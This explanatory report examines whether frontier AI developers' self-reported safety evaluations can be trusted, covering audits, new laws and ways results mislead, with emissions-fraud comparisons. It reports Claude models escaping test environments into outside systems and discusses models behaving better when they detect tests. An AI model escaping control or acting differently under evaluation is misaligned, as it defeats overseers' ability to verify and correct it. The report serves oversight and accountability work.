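# Making self-reported frontier AI safety evaluations trustworthy

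## What do AI developers report about safety, and who checks it today?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that build some of the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, their staff test whether it could do serious damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems without human direction. They also test how the model behaves, including whether it deceives people, and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. A self-reported safety evaluation is a test of this kind that the developer both runs and reports. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its test results and safety measures.

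Outsiders rely on system cards because much of the other evidence about a model's safety is confidential. Some of it is confidential for good reason, since a full account of how a model could assist in a poisoning would be useful to poisoners. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares the system card to a company's financial statements. Managers prepare those statements and an independent auditor then examines the records behind them, but AI has no comparable routine yet.

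### From a test to a line in a system card

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers usually test in two stages. First, the company's own teams measure whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability the company has decided to treat as dangerous. If it does, they add safeguards and then measure whether these work well enough for the company to go ahead.

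In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether a new model could guide a novice through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Its staff first set a threshold, such as 60 correct answers out of 100. They then write the questions and decide which parts of the work to cover. Choosing what to cover is difficult because a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology and give the company little evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum itself raises this problem.

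Next, staff choose which version of the model to test and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and further training. They run the test on the company's own systems and score the answers against a rubric that the company wrote or chose. The model scores 58, below the company's threshold of 60 for biological risk. Managers approve the release, and the company writes in the system card that the model remained below the threshold.

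The developer controls every step in that sequence, from choosing the threshold to wording the card. It can invite outsiders at several points to check how it ran its tests, try their own methods, or provide expertise it lacks. But the developer decides when outsiders take part and how deeply they can investigate. Readers of the finished card see the final wording but very little of the earlier steps.

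For that line in the card to be trustworthy, the figure has to be accurate, meaning that a competent tester who examined the same model in the same way should get a score close to 58. The card also has to include unfavourable results. If staff tested a second version of the model more intensively and it scored 71, readers need to know. Someone outside the company has to be able to confirm both points, because readers may not be able to tell from the card whether results were left out.

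Developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. These disclosures are evidence of candour, but they give no way to estimate how many incidents the companies left out.

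### Who checks, and with what access

Brundage and colleagues describe outside testing as it stood at the turn of 2026. Several of them work at organisations that do this testing, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, and they relied on their own experience where published evidence was lacking. They are well informed about a field that publishes little, but some of their employers would gain from the larger market for audits that they recommend.

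Nearly every engagement they describe rests on a confidential contract that the developer and the tester negotiate case by case. The contract sets what the tester may examine and publish, and regulators and the public rarely see its terms. Participation is voluntary. Testers need to stay on good terms with the company to get access to its next model, and Brundage and colleagues worry that this creates pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize that access.

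Most testers get the same access as an ordinary user: they send the model inputs and read its outputs, known as black-box access. A few developers have given more access to a few partners, chiefly METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They have shared some of the model's chain-of-thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), some internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the usual safeguards and so give a better idea of the worst it could do. Companies have also given testers private assurances on specific points, and there is one known case of a staff interview. Access to training data or to the model's internal workings remains very rare.

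Even black-box testing runs into practical problems. Developers cap the number of queries a tester may send, sometimes at a very low level. They update models during a test, which can invalidate the results already collected. When their servers are overloaded, some companies switch to a weaker version of the model without telling anyone, and the tester may have no way to notice.

Outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days. They seldom get access more than a few weeks before launch. Certification in aviation or nuclear safety, by comparison, takes months. Outside testers also have a fraction of the staff and computing power of the developers' own safety teams, so their failure to find a dangerous ability in ten days is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

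Probably a few hundred people work full-time on outside testing of AI models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The UK institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has a far smaller budget. These figures are approximate and based on public information. They exclude conventional computer-security auditing, a mature business whose services several leading developers already buy.

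Public information about outside testing varies widely. Some system cards name the outside testers and summarise what they found. Others mention outside testing only in general terms, and Google DeepMind often refers to external testers without naming them. Readers then can't ask the testers what they did or find out whether they were free to discuss it.

The best recent practice is noticeably better. When Anthropic reported on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it let METR review the method and evidence. METR also read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. This kind of access helps with the problem of missing results, because an outsider who has read the full document can tell everyone else whether the published version leaves out something important, without the company having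 to publish the secret parts.

### Four levels of assurance

A statement that "outside experts tested the model" could describe a week of black-box queries or a year with full access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such cases. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit can support and what its readers still have to take on trust. An auditor here is an outside party that checks a company's claims using information the public cannot see.

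| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What can still slip through | Rough cost | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
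| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, samples of test logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
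| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs and say both later dates depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judge METR's review for Anthropic to be among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

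For a system card, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The audit might find a dangerous ability that the company missed, but the auditor is unlikely to discover that the company ran a test five times and published the best result. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations to verify that staff ran them as described, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. This is the lowest level at which anyone independently tests both whether the reported figures are accurate and whether they were selected fairly, though the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

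### What the rules require

Since that survey, lawmakers and the White House have added to the demand for outside checks. Most current rules require developers to report, but only a few require them to let anyone examine the report.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first such law in an American state, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear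 weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The largest developers are now legally required to report results that they used to publish voluntarily.

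The duty still leaves the developer with a good deal of control. The company writes the framework, sets its thresholds, runs the tests and writes the summary. If no outsider took part, it can comply by reporting that. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties for violations and an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can enforce this ban, and an investigator could compare the retained text with the published version, but neither provision requires anyone to check the developer's claims before suspicion arises.

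In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030. The enacted law does not require these audits. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the state's own expert report on frontier AI, which held that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". The group's objection seems right as far as it goes, because a ban on misleading statements works only when somebody can find out that a statement is misleading.

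Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats California's rules on frameworks, release reports, redactions and false statements almost word for word, and it also accepts a system card. New York is stricter in requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days.

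New York has also given the job to a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By November it had opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

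Illinois's law follows the same template as the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It also requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins only on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit of compliance is also more limited than an audit of results, because a company could follow its own published framework exactly and still run a test that measures the wrong ability.

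Developers in California publish their reports, whereas under the EU's AI Act the comparable disclosures go directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. Regulators can receive details that would be unsafe to publish, but the public then depends on them to read the disclosures critically.

The act is accompanied by a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after the models reach the market, and in exchange are presumed to comply with the act. Brundage and colleagues note that this duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. Of all these rules, the code comes closest to what a sceptical reader of system cards would want, because it covers outside tests of the models themselves, but it binds only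 the companies that sign. By January 2026 these included many developers, but not Meta or the Chinese companies.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the newest US commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditors find. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. He also told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

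The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The date for the board committee is less firm. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

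As Stan observes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The agreed milestones also don't specify how much access the auditor gets or how deep the audit should go, so a three-week AAL-1 exercise would seem to satisfy them as well as a year-long examination. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and under the accord the auditor judges whether a company's controls work and reports to the company's own board. That could improve safety inside the company a good deal, but it would help a reader of system cards only if the auditor also checked the published results and could tell the public what it found.

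Much of this caution exists because qualified auditors are scarce. The California committee put off its proposed audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, and the EU code excuses companies that cannot find anyone suitable. Brundage and colleagues think that existing organisations, by drawing on neighbouring fields, could probably audit all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but not immediately at the highest. Six companies hiring auditors before the new year are therefore likely to get audits at the lower levels.

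## In what ways can a reported safety result mislead?

A developer can mislead the readers of a system card in six main ways. It can invent a figure, test a different version of the model from the one it releases, make too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, leave tests out, let test questions leak into the training data, or word a conclusion so vaguely that nobody can check it. Only inventing a figure requires lying, and several of the others can happen by accident.

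The best-documented cases of misleading results involve capability scores, such as those for mathematics or chat, because companies advertise these scores and outsiders can often repeat the tests. A company wants a high score for capability and usually a low one for dangerous ability, but much the same methods can distort both.

### Invented figures

Nobody appears to have shown that a frontier developer invented a safety result. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders rarely get the access they would need to expose an invented figure. They would need either the original test logs, with every question, answer and score, or a chance to repeat the test on the same model.

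The closest example concerns capability. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results for Llama 4, a family of models Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reports. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models. If so, the scores were real, but readers would have wrongly assumed that one model earned them all.

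### Testing a different version

One of those scores came from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, which scores models by having visitors vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers to their prompt. Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had tuned for conversation. When LMArena later tested the version the public could download, it ranked 32nd, behind older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which Llama 4 tended to give longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

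Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports this reply and notes in Meta's favour that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. LMArena, however, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. By September 2025, LMArena had a policy of listing only generally available models.

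On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

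The other case is GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI published a system card only for Thinking. The blog post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research and cyberattacks. The post reports no known safety evaluation of Pro and traces the same gap back at least to an earlier model, o3-pro. OpenAI may have tested Pro privately, but a reader who used the Thinking card to judge Pro would be relying on results for a weaker system.

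An outsider could catch a swapped model by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model's files with one from the model customers use. If Google's explanation is right, this check would miss Deep Think, because the fingerprints would match even though the new mode performed far better. The outsider would also need the settings, including how much computing power the model may use on each answer and which tools it has.

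### Weak elicitation

Settings like these are part of elicitation, and they can decide whether a model passes. For example, a developer might have 100 dangerous tasks and be required to add safeguards if the model completes 50 or more. Staff start with the least effort, giving the model one attempt at each task. They then retrain it to stop refusing, let it run code and search the scientific literature, and finally allow ten attempts per task, counting the task as completed if any attempt works.

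| Testing conditions (each row keeps the changes above it) | Tasks completed out of 100 | Result against the limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools, refusals in place | 38 | Below |
| Retrained to stop refusing | 47 | Below |
| Code and literature search | 61 | Above |
| Ten attempts per task | 69 | Above |

The company could truthfully report 38 and release the model without extra safeguards, or truthfully report 69 and hold it back. The right figure depends on whom the company is worried about. A casual user might get no more than 38, while a capable group that has found a way around the refusals could get 61. The last row is more debatable, because ten attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which one worked, and in a laboratory that might take ten experiments. A developer therefore has to fix the testing conditions when it sets the limit, because otherwise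 it can choose them after seeing the scores.

To judge a result like this, an outsider needs to know the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing power and any extra training. Transcripts of the failures would help even more, because they show whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or had no way to run its code. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked for such details in three of the fullest reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports fully described elicitation.

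The format of the questions can also hide a real improvement in a dangerous skill. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have hidden the improvement deliberately, since it disclosed its format and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

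The best-known dispute over testing conditions concerns a capability test, FrontierMath, which is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each problem. Other companies' models solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a TechCrunch article reposted by Business Ghana.

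OpenAI's test used more computing power than Epoch's, and 180 problems rather than 290. OpenAI had also tested a prerelease model, as Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI's o3*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI explained that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, close to Epoch's. So the 25% was probably genuine, but it described a system that customers could not use. Tools alone can move scores on this benchmark a long way. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives figures for the smaller o3-mini of 20% with eight tries per problem and 32% with a Python tool.

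### Leaving tests out

A developer that runs several tests can also choose which result to publish. The most closely studied example again comes from Chatbot Arena and concerns capability rather than safety. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that LMArena let companies privately test many unreleased variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

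A company that tests several variants of a model and reports only the highest score will, on average, overstate that variant's skill. Each score reflects some luck as well as skill, and the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck. The Leaderboard Illusion reports a test of how much luck matters, in which the same model was entered twice on Chatbot Arena under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

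LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the error margins of the two scores overlap, and that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit variants under a policy it had published in March 2024. LMArena seems to have the better case on the size of the gain, especially as Singh and colleagues give it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another.

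But LMArena's correction works because people keep voting after a model is published, whereas the figure in a system card stays as it was on release day. Suppose a model is close to a safety limit and has a 30% chance of scoring below it on any run. If staff run the test five times and publish the lowest score, the chance that the published score is below the limit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

An outsider can detect this only with a full list of the runs. The list would be most convincing if the developer gave it to someone outside before testing began and backed it up with computing records that would reveal any unlisted runs. Outside testers would also have to be free to publish what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of 12 developers' written safety policies, found no commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression,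 and gave all 12 a score of 0% on this point. Some developers may allow it in practice without having promised to.

Sometimes the whole report is visibly missing. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) described this as a breach of commitments Google made at the White House in 2023 and at a later international summit. The Gemini report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June, about three months after the launch. Even an accurate report can come too late for people who had to decide in April whether to use the model.

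### Test questions in the training data

If a model has seen the test questions during training, a high score may show memory more than skill. FrontierMath raised this concern. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

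The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, could not vouch for OpenAI's score until Epoch had run its own test. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and the lower score Epoch later found has other plausible explanations. But outsiders had no way to confirm that OpenAI had complied.

Someone with access to the training data can check whether a model was trained on the test questions by searching the data for them. An outsider can write new questions that the developer has never seen and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. Neither check is routine. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

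Leaked test questions probably do less harm in tests of dangerous ability than in tests of good behaviour. A model that has memorised the answers to a virology exam will look more dangerous than it is, which a company has little reason to want. But a model trained on the exact requests in a refusal test could learn to refuse them while still answering reworded versions. Familiar questions might also help it notice that it is being tested, a separate problem called evaluation awareness.

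### Claims too vague to check

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The dispute, which Fortune (2026) covered, was about OpenAI's own safety framework, which the watchdog read as requiring extra safeguards once a model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disagreed, saying the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

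More data might not have settled OpenAI's safety case on long-range autonomy. Fortune reports that OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. To check OpenAI's claim, an outsider would need a definition of long-range autonomy, a named test for it and a failing score, all written down before the test.

Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined specified what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion about the model's abilities. They also noted that Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 bioweapons questions but published no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a procedure. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores for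 the six tests, Gemini was ahead on three and plausibly level on the others, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test. Readers who saw only Google's comparison could miss that Gemini may be as good as experts on these tests, which is much more alarming than an improvement over earlier models.

### How complete are the published reports?

Reed and colleagues compared the three reports with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of what outsiders need to assess a chemical or biological test. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8. None of the reports met the remaining 7. Individual tests were reported less completely. The most complete one at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria in the Claude report, 11 of 20 in the o3 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. The researchers picked unusually open companies, so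 reporting across the industry was probably less complete.

Broader surveys also find large gaps, although they measure different things. Wan and colleagues score companies' transparency on topics ranging from training data to customers, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. They also made some criteria stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged and assessed a different group of companies, which may explain part of the drop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is more relevant here because it scores companies' commitments to share evaluation results. Those scores range from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%.

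The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the most recent of these assessments, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on how they assess risk, including their testing and use of outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Among other gaps, the reviewers found no results from xAI on whether its models could carry out AI research. The grades are expert opinions and reflect both the quality of a company's testing and how fully the company reports it.

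Reporting is also thin outside catastrophic risk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. Developers reported little on topics such as bias and environmental impact, and their reporting on those two was declining. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or met a legal requirement. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, covering a wider range of models, on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that many mentioned safety evaluation but few described it in depth.

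Even fuller reports would be hard to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) looked at a week of major releases in September 2026 and found that companies often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools and settings. A complete report can also describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising such reports, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it measures only how much they reported. A company could fully document the 38-out-of-100 test above, and the test would still have missed what the model can do with tools.

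## How were emissions reports falsified, and what exposed them?

Outsiders have rarely been able to check AI developers' safety results, so most of what we know about falsified results comes from other industries. Pollution control offers some of the best evidence. Car makers, factories and power stations have reported their own emissions for decades, regulators set numerical limits, and someone else can often measure the same exhaust again. If the second measurement exceeds a limit that the reported figure met, the report was a false pass.

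### Volkswagen's defeat device

Before selling a new model in the United States, a car maker must show that the model meets emissions standards. The company runs and pays for the tests itself. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two further checks. The company tests cars again after production, under a programme it controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory.

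Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests by using a defeat device, software that detects a test and makes the engine run cleaner only then. It detected tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On a test bench, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. In normal driving, the software weakened the pollution controls, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software, and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

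The fraud came to light because a non-profit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road. It paid researchers at West Virginia University to road-test three diesels sold in America: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the US standard allowed, but the BMW was able to meet it. That made it harder to blame the road test or to argue that no diesel could comply.

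Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem had caused the high readings and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation, according to the Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company later paid billions of dollars in penalties.

The EPA's laboratory tests were independent of Volkswagen, but they missed the fraud because they followed the procedure that the software could recognise. European governments did more of their own testing before cars went on sale, but they also missed it. Yacobucci notes that the EPA had already been finding defeat devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen itself of using one in 1973.

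Evaluation awareness creates a similar difficulty for AI. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an honest outsider who repeats the developer's test may get the same misleading result. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, whereas a model could learn to recognise them without anyone at the company intending it.

### Hino's invented engine data

Hino Motors, a truck maker owned by Toyota, also tested its own engines at its own expense. Between 2010 and 2019 it applied for US certification of more than 50 engine families. Its engineers regularly altered test data, ran tests improperly or made up results without testing, according to the EPA's *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary*. They also failed to disclose software that could weaken the emission controls.

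The motive seems to have been ordinary pressure at work. Hino's president said the engine development teams knew they couldn't meet their targets, felt compelled to falsify results and then covered it up, according to the Associated Press article *Japan truck maker Hino says emissions data faked for 20 years*.

The EPA says it discovered the problem through confirmatory testing, in which the agency tests a manufacturer's engines itself. Hino says it voluntarily disclosed the problem to US authorities in 2019, according to NTD's *Toyota Subsidiary Hino Motors Pleads Guilty to Emissions Fraud Scheme*. Both accounts could be true if the agency's tests raised questions and Hino then explained the results. Unlike Volkswagen's software, Hino's fabricated data could not make an engine run cleaner in another laboratory, so repeating the test was enough to expose the fabrication.

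Asking Hino about misconduct had revealed much less. In 2016, Japan's transport ministry asked the company to report any misconduct in its emissions and fuel efficiency tests, and Hino answered falsely, according to Net Zero Investor's *Hino Motors admits misconduct in emissions-related testing*. When Hino admitted misconduct in March 2022, it dated the falsification to around 2016, but a committee of outside experts then found evidence going back to at least October 2003, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Toyota unit falsified emissions data from at least 2003, probe finds*. Later in 2022, Toyota acknowledged that an on-site inspection by the ministry had uncovered further wrongdoing after the committee reported.

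The ministry revoked the certification of the affected engines. By then, Hino had sold about 115,500 vehicles of the three models it withdrew in Japan, according to Fortune's *Toyota sees shares tank after truck unit admits to cheating* (2022). In the United States, the EPA cancelled the certificates for roughly 110,000 engines, its largest action of that kind. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hino Motors Ltd* (2025), Hino pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy on 19 March 2025, and the court fined it $521.76 million and barred it from importing its diesel engines for five years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hino Motors, a Toyota Subsidiary, Agrees to Plead Guilty* puts the American settlements at a total of more than $1.6 billion.

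### Measuring firms in South Korea

South Korean plants have to measure the pollution from their chimneys and submit the results to local government. They may take the readings themselves or hire a licensed measuring firm, which they choose and pay.

In April 2019, South Korea's environment ministry announced that 235 companies had manipulated emissions data since 2015. Gao reports in *Samsung, LG investigated as 'Hazegate' scandal festers in South Korea* that some of them had colluded with measuring firms to falsify more than 13,000 results. Gao was writing for China's state broadcaster, which had an interest in the story because many South Koreans blame China for their smog, but the totals come from the ministry.

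Many of the plants were around Yeosu, a centre of the petrochemical industry on the south coast. ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, reports that LG Chem colluded with four measuring firms (*LG Chem 2022 Controversies*, 2022) and that Hanwha used fabricated results to avoid paying for its sulphur oxide emissions (*Hanwha Solutions 2022 Controversies*, 2022). False readings could therefore save a plant money as well as make it appear to comply with the law.

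Investigators found much of the evidence in the measuring firms' own records. The ministry said most of the false records showed one employee taking readings in several places at the same time. Investigators also found phone messages in which plant staff asked for lower figures.

LG Chem apologised and said it would shut the facility involved. Samsung, which was also under investigation, denied ever asking a measuring firm to change a figure. Prosecutors pursued six companies, and some heads of measuring firms elsewhere in the country also faced criminal charges. Asia Economy reports that a Daegu court upheld a suspended six-month prison sentence for the head of one firm, who had made up readings.

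The practice reached well beyond Yeosu. South Korea's national audit office examined 174 measuring firms and found that most had contracted for more work than they could do and had issued false records. Kang's *Changwon City Reports 14,511 Cases of Illegal Activities* reports that 14,511 of 27,363 records (53%) from five firms in another industrial city were false. The audit office also criticised the lack of any system for verifying the records, even though officials regularly inspected the firms.

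### China's carbon consultancies

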